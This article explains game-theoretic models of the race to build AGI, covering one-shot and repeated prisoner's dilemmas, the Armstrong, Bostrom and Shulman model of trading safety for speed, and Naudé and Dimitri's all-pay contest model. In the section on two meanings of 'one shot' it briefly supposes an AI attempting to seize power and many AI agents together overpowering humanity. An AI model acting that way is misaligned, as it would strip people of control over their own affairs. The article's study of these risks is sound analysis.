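# Is the Race to Build AGI a One-Shot Game? First-Mover Lock-In and Race Models

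## What a one-shot game is, and the argument that the AGI race is one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than a single task such as playing chess. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Several companies are racing to build it first, and many people also see a race between the United States and China.

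Some writers argue that the race to build AGI has only one round, because whoever succeeds first settles the outcome and the losers get no later chance to punish the winner or try again. If they are right, much of what restrains rivals elsewhere would not apply. A country that breaks a fishing quota has to deal with its neighbours again next season, and a country that launches nuclear missiles has to expect retaliation. The idea of a one-shot game comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and assessing the argument requires a few terms from that field.

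### Racing once and racing repeatedly

A game has players, here companies or states. Each player has a payoff for every possible outcome, a number that represents how much the player values that outcome. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between racing and holding back for safety, without knowing the other's choice. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
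| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, since its payoffs are the same. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mutual racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

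If the payoff from racing against a restrained rival is 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a rushed system is likely to go wrong, the game becomes a coordination game known as a stag hunt. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival who holds back, while racing is still the best reply to a rival who races. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both players hold back and one in which both race. Each player will hold back only if they are confident enough that the other will too.

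In a one-shot game, the players play only once, so they can't reward or punish each other's choices in a later round. Discussions of the AGI race often conflate this with a prisoner's dilemma, which is defined by the players' payoffs rather than by how often they play. Players can repeat a prisoner's dilemma for years, and a one-shot game can have other payoffs, such as those of a coordination game.

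When the race goes on for years, restraint becomes possible even with the original payoffs. These are T = 5 (the temptation to race alone), R = 3 (the reward for mutual restraint), P = 1 (the punishment for mutual racing) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff, for holding back alone). *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four numbers, which are standard in the field. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability, and that both players adopt the harshest policy available, which is to hold back until the other races once and then race forever.

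A player who keeps holding back collects 3 in every round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ) in all. A player who breaks ranks gets 5 at once and then 1 in each round that follows, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

and this simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. For any prisoner's dilemma, the condition under this policy is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

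A player who breaks the agreement gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so one expected later round is just enough to cancel the gain. The players expect exactly one when δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 points and a breach 14. At δ = 0.2, restraint is worth 3.75 and a breach 5.25, so the agreement collapses. At δ = 0, the game is one-shot, and restraint is again worth 3 and a breach 5.

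The threshold also depends on the size of the prize. If T rises from 5 to 101 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.98. A large enough temptation can therefore lead players to defect despite the threat of retaliation, even when they will almost certainly meet again.

Repeating the game makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. However long the game lasts, it is also an equilibrium for both players to race in every round, whatever the other does. Repetition can even intensify competition, as Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a model that starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China.

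The calculation also depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. Suppose both know that there will be exactly ten. In round ten there is no future cooperation to protect, so both race. Since both will race in round ten whatever happens in round nine, neither can deter the other from racing in round nine by threatening to retaliate, so both race then too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every round before it. This argument is called backward induction, and it works for any known, finite number of rounds.

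Racing in the last round is the better choice whatever a player thinks of its rival, but backward induction supports racing in the first round only if each player is sure that the other will reason all the way back from the last. People often don't reason this way. *Prisoner's Dilemma*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts informal experiments from around 1950 in which Howard Raiffa found that neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects played as backward induction predicts.

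### The argument in steps

The case for calling the AGI race one-shot comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The race has a recognisable finish.
2. The first to reach it gains a lasting and decisive advantage.
3. The losers cannot retaliate or catch up afterwards.
4. So the threat of future punishment cannot restrain anyone now.

In the calculation above, the second premise makes T enormous and the third sets δ to zero. Either could break an agreement that relies on retaliation, and the third does so whatever the payoffs are.

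People who hold the view rarely set out the argument this way, but its parts are easy to find. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post written against the view, quotes two of them at length. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind" and that any arms-control arrangement would therefore be extremely unstable. Hunter Ash focuses on retaliation. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and mutual deterrence depends on this. Ash argues that, on the assumptions of people worried about AI safety, building AGI is the same act as firing it, so once a country learns that its rival has succeeded, it is too late to start its own project in reply. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* adds that when the first mover's advantage is this large, deterrence gives way to pre-emption, and each side has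 a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system merely to be first.

Formal models often assume the premises of the one-shot argument. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the game ends when one player deploys AGI, and the follower's expected share of the market is about zero. Assuming that the first deployment ends the game is a legitimate way to work out what would follow, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true. Much the same applies to the two models that founded this literature. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that give up safety for speed, while Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri model teams that decide whether to enter a winner-takes-all race and how much to invest. Other models divide the race into several rounds of development, such as *To regulate or not* (2019), in which each round has a safe or an unsafe move.

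Events in September 2026 cast doubt on the first premise, which seems the least controversial of the three. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that at the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then closed the press briefing by welcoming everyone to the AGI era. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and no generally accepted test exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lacks faculties that others treat as essential.

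Some experts think AGI has already been reached and others think it is still to come, so reaching it is not the kind of event that ends a game. Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that what matters is the capability that brings the decisive advantage, whatever it is called. Many of them have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, more than AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. But this reply defines the finish line as the point where the decisive advantage begins. The first premise then adds nothing, and the argument depends entirely on whether such an advantage exists and lasts. That claim is disputed, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on a possible moratorium, credits Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum with important challenges to it.

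The argument also has a gap between its premises and its conclusion. The premises rule out punishment after the race ends but not before, when a rival who has noticed the breach can still speed up, cut off supplies or worse. Ash closes the gap by imagining a project that a country builds in secret and then switches on, but secrecy is an extra assumption that needs its own defence. Whether threats can work in the rounds before a single decisive event is a separate question with its own models.

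Even if the argument is correct, it removes only one source of restraint. A player may still hold back because a regulator forces it to, or because it fears what its own system would do. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their view, the race's finality is part of what makes it so dangerous to enter.

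### A compact statement of the view

*Why AGI is not like climate change*, a personal essay posted on a blog in July 2025, makes most of the argument that the AGI race is a one-shot game in a few pages. It has no data or formal model, but its comparison with other global problems is unusually explicit.

The essayist ranks outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for two players and for humanity. Overfishing starts as a prisoner's dilemma. Each fleet does best by overfishing while the others hold back, but if all of them overfish, humanity gets its worst outcome. The game changes over time because cooperating fleets can punish cheaters and the declining fishery leaves less to gain by cheating. Eventually each fleet gains more from a healthy fishery than from anything it could take by cheating, and the game becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is best for the players and for humanity.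 The essay describes climate change as following the same course more slowly.

AGI is supposed to lack everything that drives this change. Using AGI does not deplete it, and a leader may even extend its lead. Rivals cannot see a capabilities lead or a lax safety culture the way they can see an empty sea. There are also no repeated rounds, though the essayist says only that "the most pessimistic AGI race models look more like a single round". The players' ranking of outcomes therefore stays the same. Mutual restraint gives humanity a 4 but each player only a 3, and a player can still get a 4 by being the only one to race.

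Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for the argument because they also involved enormous stakes and a first-mover advantage, yet the nuclear powers managed some cooperation. The essayist concedes the similarity but says AGI lacks several things that stabilised nuclear competition. A country can retaliate after a first nuclear strike, but nobody has a comparable response to a rival's superintelligence. Nuclear tests leave seismic and atmospheric traces that other countries can detect, whereas AI development happens inside data centres. The nuclear powers also had decades to develop diplomacy, while AI may allow only years.

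The essayist treats two ways out of a prisoner's dilemma as one. In the first, the payoffs stay the same and fear of retaliation keeps the players from defecting, as in the calculation with δ. In the second, the payoffs change until nobody wants to defect. A single round rules out only the first. The essayist sees that the second remains open and calls it an escape hatch. If racing makes the winner more likely to lose control of what it builds, then racing alone is worth closer to 1 than to 4, and the game starts to turn into a stag hunt even without a second round. The essayist also doubts that the prize is permanent, because hacking, theft of models and the spread of openly available ones make a winner unlikely to stay ahead.

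That is a large concession for an essay that calls the dilemma permanent. The essayist answers that the prize need not be real, because decision-makers only have to believe in it. This may well explain why people race. But it means the game is one-shot only because the players believe it is. Evidence can change that belief, and if it is false, the losers will find out afterwards that they had another move.

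### Two meanings of "one shot"

Writers on AI safety also use "one shot" in a sense that involves no competitor. Yudkowsky, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that humanity gets one try at making superintelligence safe, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again. He compares the problem to that of a space probe. NASA's engineers designed the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could repair faults after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact, so they could not send a fix.

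Yudkowsky argues that a project can be one-shot even if its parts are not. A shoe company, for example, gets many tries at designing a good shoe but usually only one at staying in business. Similarly, the fact that AI companies release one model after another does not by itself show that their race as a whole is a repeated game, since those releases could all lead up to one event that nobody can respond to.

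Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, is more guarded. He ties the "first critical try" to the first moment at which AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He thinks that moment need never come for any single AI system if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to it. It might also come more than once, as developers build still more powerful systems. And people can learn from smaller failures, for instance by catching an AI in a failed attempt to seize power. Yudkowsky doubts that such lessons will still apply to systems that could succeed. One reply under his post fairly describes this as a disagreement about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones.

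Either kind of one-shotness can hold without the other. A single worldwide project would have no race to win but might still get only one try at safety. Conversely, the first company to succeed could have a system that obeys it and whose faults it can repair, and use that system to shut out every competitor for good. That would settle the race in one round while still giving the engineers as many tries at safety as they need. Carlsmith describes another possibility, in which many AI agents could together overpower humanity though none could do so alone. That could happen while companies are still overtaking one another.

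Some models assume both that there is a single round of competition and that nobody could switch off a system that had gone wrong. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, for example, supposes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, whether or not it does what its makers want. This keeps the mathematics simple, but the two assumptions need different evidence. A rival catching up within months would be evidence against a single round of competition, but it wouldn't show whether a faulty system could be switched off.

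## Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman: giving up safety for speed in a single round

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use a few lines of algebra to work out how much safety developers would give up in a one-shot race, where the first to finish wins and each does what is best for itself. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report in 2013, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

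### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability, which is how fast it could build AGI if it took no precautions. This number is drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AGI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s, its own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

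The size of μ determines how much a team can gain by skipping safety precautions. At μ = 1, the weakest possible team could match the strongest by dropping every precaution while the strongest kept all of its own. At μ = 10, differences in capability are usually much larger than anything a team could gain that way.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman leave out values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

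Enmity, e, can be high or low for reasons other than hatred. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, note that firms may be less bothered by losing if the first mover's advantage is weak, or if a disaster would damage a wider economy they care about. A belief that the winner gains a lasting and decisive advantage, the second premise of the one-shot argument, would therefore mean a high e in this model.

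### When no team knows how good it is

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to reality, because AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. The teams are then in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so replacing a rival as the winner is worth se, and the expected gain from the cut is ε × se/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its project is now less likely to succeed by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

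se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

with a ceiling of 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, a team that cuts safety by 0.01 when both start at full safety gains 0.01 and loses 0.005, so both will cut. As safety falls, winning is more likely to end in disaster, so the gain from cutting shrinks. At s = 0.5 the gain is 0.005, equal to the loss, so neither team wants to cut further and the risk of disaster is 0.50. If e is 0.5 instead, the gain and loss are already equal at full safety, so neither team cuts and the risk is zero.

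### When teams know their own capability, or everyone's

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. More capable teams can afford more safety and still finish ahead, so the most capable team wins. A team with capability x therefore wins with probability (x/μ)^(n−1). Weighing gain against loss as before, but separately for each value of x, gives

s × e(n − 1) = x(1 − s′),

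where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is a straight line, s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses half its capability. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average, so the winner's average safety is 1/3 and the risk is 0.67.

With public information, every team knows every capability, and the outcome depends on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and e = 0.5. In equilibrium, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To draw level, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to 0.2, and a win at that level is worth 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the follower has no reason to cut further. If the leader added precautions, it would lose the race.

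In general, if the leader's safety is s, the follower can win only by setting its own safety below s − gap. It stops competing when winning that way is worth no more than (1 − e)s, its expected payoff if the leader wins. This gives s = gap/e, up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, the average gap is 1/3, so the risk is again 0.67.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster in each case.

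| Information | Probability of disaster when μ is small | When μ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − μ/(en), for μ < en | 0 |
| Private | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), for μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)μ^n) |
| Public | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), for μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) |

At μ = 1 the formulas give these risks:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
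|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

These numbers show which conditions make the race more dangerous, but they are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for real developers.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that learns it is weak risks little by cutting safety, because it will probably lose anyway and its safety level matters only if it wins. Those cuts narrow the lead of stronger teams. With two teams and e = 1, each team's score is half its capability, so the possible scores span only half the range of capabilities, and a given cut in safety overtakes twice as many possible rivals. Even the strongest possible team, with x = μ, chooses no more safety than it would in ignorance, because μ/(en − e + 1) is never larger than μ/(en) when e is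 at most 1. Every weaker team chooses less safety than the strongest unless both choose the maximum.

Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from true knowledge. They go further in their abstract, saying that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. This doesn't hold in their formulas when enmity is low. In the second row of the table, making capabilities public reduces the risk from 0.56 to 0.42.

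The reason is that public information lets a leader see when it can be careful without being overtaken. At e = 0.5, a leader who is at least 0.5 ahead can take every precaution, because the follower would rather have half the value of a safe success than win with a system that will probably fail. Gaps that large occur in a quarter of two-team races at μ = 1. With private information, a strong team can't tell whether its lead is large or small, so even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.67.

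When the gap is small, the leader has to take large risks to stay ahead. This is why public information leads to more risk than private information when enmity is high and capability matters a lot. For two teams with e = 1, raising μ from 2 to 4 reduces the risk from 0.33 to 0.08 with private information, but only from 0.42 to 0.23 with public information. Under private information, a dangerous winner is one with low capability, and such a team wins only if all the others are weak too, which quickly becomes unlikely as μ grows. Under public information, the winner is dangerous whenever the second team is close behind, however capable both are.

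Adding teams raises the risk in the no-information case, at least where safety is incomplete, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. It also raises the risk when information is public, because the top two of five teams, for example, are usually closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race.

With private information, more teams can make the race safer if capability matters enough. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, a team cuts its safety if its capability is below 1.5 in a two-team race, or below 3 in a five-team race. The winner is below the threshold only if every team is, which happens in 9% of two-team races and about 8% of five-team races. When it does happen, the best of five teams is usually closer to the threshold and more careful. The overall risk is therefore 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. At this level of enmity, adding teams lowers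 the risk only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk with two teams is already down to about 5%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

### Where the single round enters

Armstrong and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the AGI race has only one round. Each team chooses its safety level once, and the loser receives 1 − e for good, with no chance to catch up or retaliate. Because the race is over once everyone has chosen, no team can respond to a rival's cut in safety, or add precautions halfway through if its own system's behavior alarms it. Bova and colleagues call the model a "static n-player game", and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, class it among the games in which firms make "once-and-for-all decisions".

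The single round also limits what the information result means. "Public information" here is knowledge of how capable rivals are, not of what they are doing about safety, so the result is no argument against letting developers monitor each other's conduct. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race that unfolds over time and find that being able to see a rival stop makes cooperation easier.

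Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in practice each team might cut its safety a little, then a little more as the others do the same, in a "ratchet effect" that ends at the equilibrium. They also mention a dynamic version of the model as a possible refinement. But the ratchet is hard to reconcile with a single round. If teams have time to see each other's cuts and respond, they also have time to threaten a response in advance, as in the repeated game where players hold back until someone races. The equilibrium of the one-round game is then one possible outcome of the race, but not necessarily the only one.

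They also raise the possibility of agreements that would move teams away from the equilibrium, particularly when μ is low and the race is most dangerous. With two ignorant teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each expects a payoff of 0.25 at the equilibrium. If both kept a promise of full safety, each would expect 0.5. But a team that secretly cut its safety to about 0.82 would win two races in three and expect 0.54, while the other would expect 0.33. In a single round nobody can punish the cheat later, so the agreement needs outside enforcement, such as by a court or regulator. Trust also helps, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman warn that keeping capabilities secret, which their own result sometimes favours, could make it harder to build.

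Bova and colleagues examine the windfall clause, under which developers pledge to give away a share of any extremely large profits from AI. If the winner has to give away much of the prize, losing is less bad, so firms behave as if enmity were lower. Suppose that firms pledge half the prize to causes, and that they regard the prize going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster (the same scale as for enmity). Their formula then multiplies e by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. An enmity of 0.8 becomes 0.5, and for two teams with public information and μ = 1, the risk of disaster falls from 0.59 to 0.42. Each firm's expected payoff rises from about 0.25 to 0.35, even after the donation.

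So the firms have good reason to sign. The pledge works by making the race less like winner-takes-all, but the winner has to pay after the race is over. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. The pledge becomes less reliable the more decisive the first success is, because the losers have less power to make the winner pay.

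### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it leads by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. They keep the score as capability minus safety, but a state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability

exp(m·k₁)/(exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

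They call m decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the original one.

Adding luck changes part of the result about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that ignorance is still at least as safe as private information, so learning one's own capability never makes the race safer. But whether public information is safer than private information now depends on m as well as on enmity. In their main illustration, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer below m = 6 and private information is safer above it. At the same μ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give almost exactly the same risk, 0.49, for both, so luck alone can determine which is safer even when enmity is high.

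When capabilities are public, the race is close and luck plays little part, even a small cut in safety can greatly improve a state's chance of winning. As luck matters more, the same cut helps much less, and both states quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states, which are usually some way behind their rivals. A moderate amount of luck barely changes what they gain by cutting safety, so they become careful more slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosing capabilities is useful while a technology is new and progress uncertain, but dangerous near the end of a well-understood race.

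Their historical examples are less convincing than their mathematics. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately judged that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the build-up might not have happened if Soviet leaders had backed up their boasts with evidence. But the Americans acted on a false estimate of Soviet strength, whereas states in the private-information model know the true odds. The fact that the Americans built many missiles quickly also doesn't show that they skimped on safety.

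The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. If the eventual loser's tests can also cause a disaster, the race becomes more dangerous in every case the authors solve or simulate. Each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer.

### More firms, more resources

The effect of extra competitors depends heavily on the model of the race. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) also has every player choose once, but all of them develop a working product, and the least restrained player determines the risk of catastrophe. This risk is highest with two players, provided that the value of winning is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. With more players, a small cut in safety is less likely to decide who wins.

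A year later, Polborn and two colleagues got the opposite result from a different model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in what the paper calls doom. Basing competition policy on either result would be unwise without knowing which model is closer to the actual industry.

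The 2026 model also has a critical market size, and firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only below it. Above it, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. This cannot happen in the 2013 model, where no outcome gives a team a lower payoff than a disaster does and no team can stay out. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

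Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on which side of the same cutoff the market is on. With few competitors, firms may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make the outcome safer, so restricting computing power could backfire.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to slower and safer development, because its competitors' best response is to slow down too. The competitors must learn of the commitment and believe it before they make their own choices, so the commitment in effect adds an earlier move to a game that otherwise has only one.

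## Naudé and Dimitri: who enters a winner-takes-all race and how much they invest

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, every team is already in the race and gives up only safety. Real developers must also pay for chips, electricity and staff, and a firm that expects to lose may not bother to enter. Naudé and Dimitri summarise their model of that decision in *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*. Their "positive conclusion" is that AGI is so difficult that few teams are ever likely to compete to build it. The race is again one-shot, since each team decides once how much to invest and cannot respond to what the others do.

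### Paying to compete

Naudé and Dimitri model the race as an all-pay contest, in which everyone bears the cost of competing but not everyone gets a prize. Election campaigns work this way, because losing candidates don't get their money back. In some all-pay contests the biggest spender always wins, but in this model spending more only raises a competitor's chance of winning.

Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. A team that invests x reaches AGI first with probability

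a·x/(b + x + rival's x).

Here a is the highest chance the team could have, however much it spent, and depends on the team's technology and knowledge. The number b measures how hard the research is. A team with no active rival has to invest b to reach half of its maximum chance. Each unit of investment costs c.

Naudé and Dimitri assume that teams maximise their chance of winning as long as they expect to break even. More investment always improves the chance, so a team keeps investing until its expected prize, a·x/(b + x + rival's x), only just covers its cost, c·x. Dividing both by x and rearranging gives

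x + rival's x = a/c − b.

The right-hand side is the team's competition coefficient, ρ, which is the largest total investment by all teams at which this team can still break even. If the total is below the highest ρ, the team with that coefficient invests more until the total reaches its ρ. By then every other team would lose money on any investment, so that team invests ρ and the rest invest nothing. If several teams tie for the highest ρ, they can divide that amount between them in any way. If no team's ρ is above zero, no team enters.

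Suppose that a is 0.4 for the first team and 0.3 for the second, and that both have c = 0.25 and b = 0.6. The coefficients are 0.4/0.25 − 0.6 = 1.0 and 0.3/0.25 − 0.6 = 0.6. The first team invests 1.0, the second stays out, and the first wins with probability 0.4 × 1.0/1.6 = 0.25. The investment costs the first team 0.25, which equals its expected prize. If AGI were worth $1 trillion, the team would spend $250 billion for a 25% chance of getting it, and there would be a 75% chance that nobody did. Even if the second team's a were 0.39, its coefficient would be 0.96 and it would still stay out.

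Naudé and Dimitri assume a team cares about profit only enough to avoid an expected loss, so it spends its entire expected prize even with no active rival. This is unusual because economists usually expect competition to cause such spending. *Search Contests* (2026) cites a result by Baye, Kovenock and de Vries that equally matched players in an all-pay auction, where the highest bid wins, together spend the full value of the prize. Players who choose at the same time spend less when spending only improves their chance of winning. In the simplest such contest, two identical players together spend half the prize and ten spend 90%. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) notes that it takes a very large number of such players to spend nearly the whole prize.

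### When the leader wants a profit

The number of entrants depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the first team maximises its expected profit instead, while the second still maximises its chance of winning. The first team then invests less, because each extra unit of investment raises its chance of winning by less than the one before. This lets the second team enter, and both invest 0.3. The first wins with probability 0.10 and expects a profit of 0.025, while the second wins with probability 0.075 and breaks even. Naudé and Dimitri's paper reverses this result at the end of its literature review, where more teams compete if the strongest maximises its chance of success. If both teams maximise profit, both enter, investing about 0.35 and 0.12.

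So the lone team spends more than the two teams do together, and the probability that AGI arrives is 0.25 with one team, compared with 0.175 with two. This undermines the good news Naudé and Dimitri see in having few competitors. They think AGI becomes harder to control as more teams compete, but their model doesn't measure control, and a race with fewer teams can be faster.

Other models support their worry better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies labs that choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, when faster progress adds to a risk of catastrophe they all share. Each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, provided the industry's total risk at a given level of research doesn't depend on that number. If each lab instead brings its own fixed source of risk, individual labs may slow down as their number grows,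 but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

The order of moves also matters. *Optimal Sequential Contests* finds that when firms enter one after another and can see what earlier entrants have invested, the first may invest so much that nobody follows. In the example above, a profit-seeking leader that could publicly commit to investing 0.6 would keep the second team out and expect a profit of 0.05, twice what it expects when both teams choose at the same time. Large spending announcements might deter rivals in the same way, although OpenAI's has not. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

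### The field in 2026

Taken literally, the model predicts one entrant unless there is an exact tie, but in 2020 Naudé and Dimitri estimated about half a dozen serious teams. They based this on the state of the industry, including data showing that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated US patent applications in machine learning.

Epoch AI tracks five top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Of the three patent leaders, only Google is on the list. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, while SpaceXAI, in fifth place, was using the equivalent of about 0.6 million. In the model, a team that far behind would normally invest nothing.

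China also has serious developers. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six of the most notable: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that a new Moonshot model rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. That makes eleven developers, though some may not be aiming for AGI or may have no realistic chance of getting there first. Naudé and Dimitri's estimate was fairly good, but their theorem doesn't explain it.

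One possible explanation is that leading firms care about profit and leave room for others. Another is that costs rise with scale. In the model, the strongest team can buy as much research as it likes at the same price per unit, but a real firm may run short of chips, power or good researchers. The model also assumes everyone knows everyone's coefficient. In practice, several firms may each believe theirs is the highest.

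Revenue may matter more than any of these, because a firm with its own customers can afford to stay in a race it will probably lose. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together burn through more than $30 billion a year. They could still break even in the model's sense, because the model counts the expected value of AGI as income. But smaller companies such as Perplexity, ElevenLabs and Cognition have each passed $500 million in revenue without winning any race. China's six leading AI firms also have substantial revenue, about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

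Firms missing from the list have not necessarily given up, either. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments. A model with a single decision can't distinguish a firm that is waiting from one that has dropped out.

### Adding a second prize

Naudé and Dimitri do consider a race that pays something short of AGI. They call this a second prize, although it rewards an advanced but not dominant AI rather than the runner-up. Suppose it is worth 0.2, and that a team gets it with probability d·x/(b + x + rival's x), with d = 0.5 for both teams. The prize adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to a in the formula for ρ, so the first team's coefficient rises to 0.5/0.25 − 0.6 = 1.4. It invests 1.4, still alone, and its chance of reaching AGI rises from 0.25 to 0.4 × 1.4/2.0 = 0.28. (The formula in the working-paper version gives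 0.35, but that is the expected value of the two prizes together.)

The second team stays out because its rival's spending reduces its chance of winning the second prize as much as its chance of winning the first. This is the model's biggest difference from an industry where companies can find separate customers.

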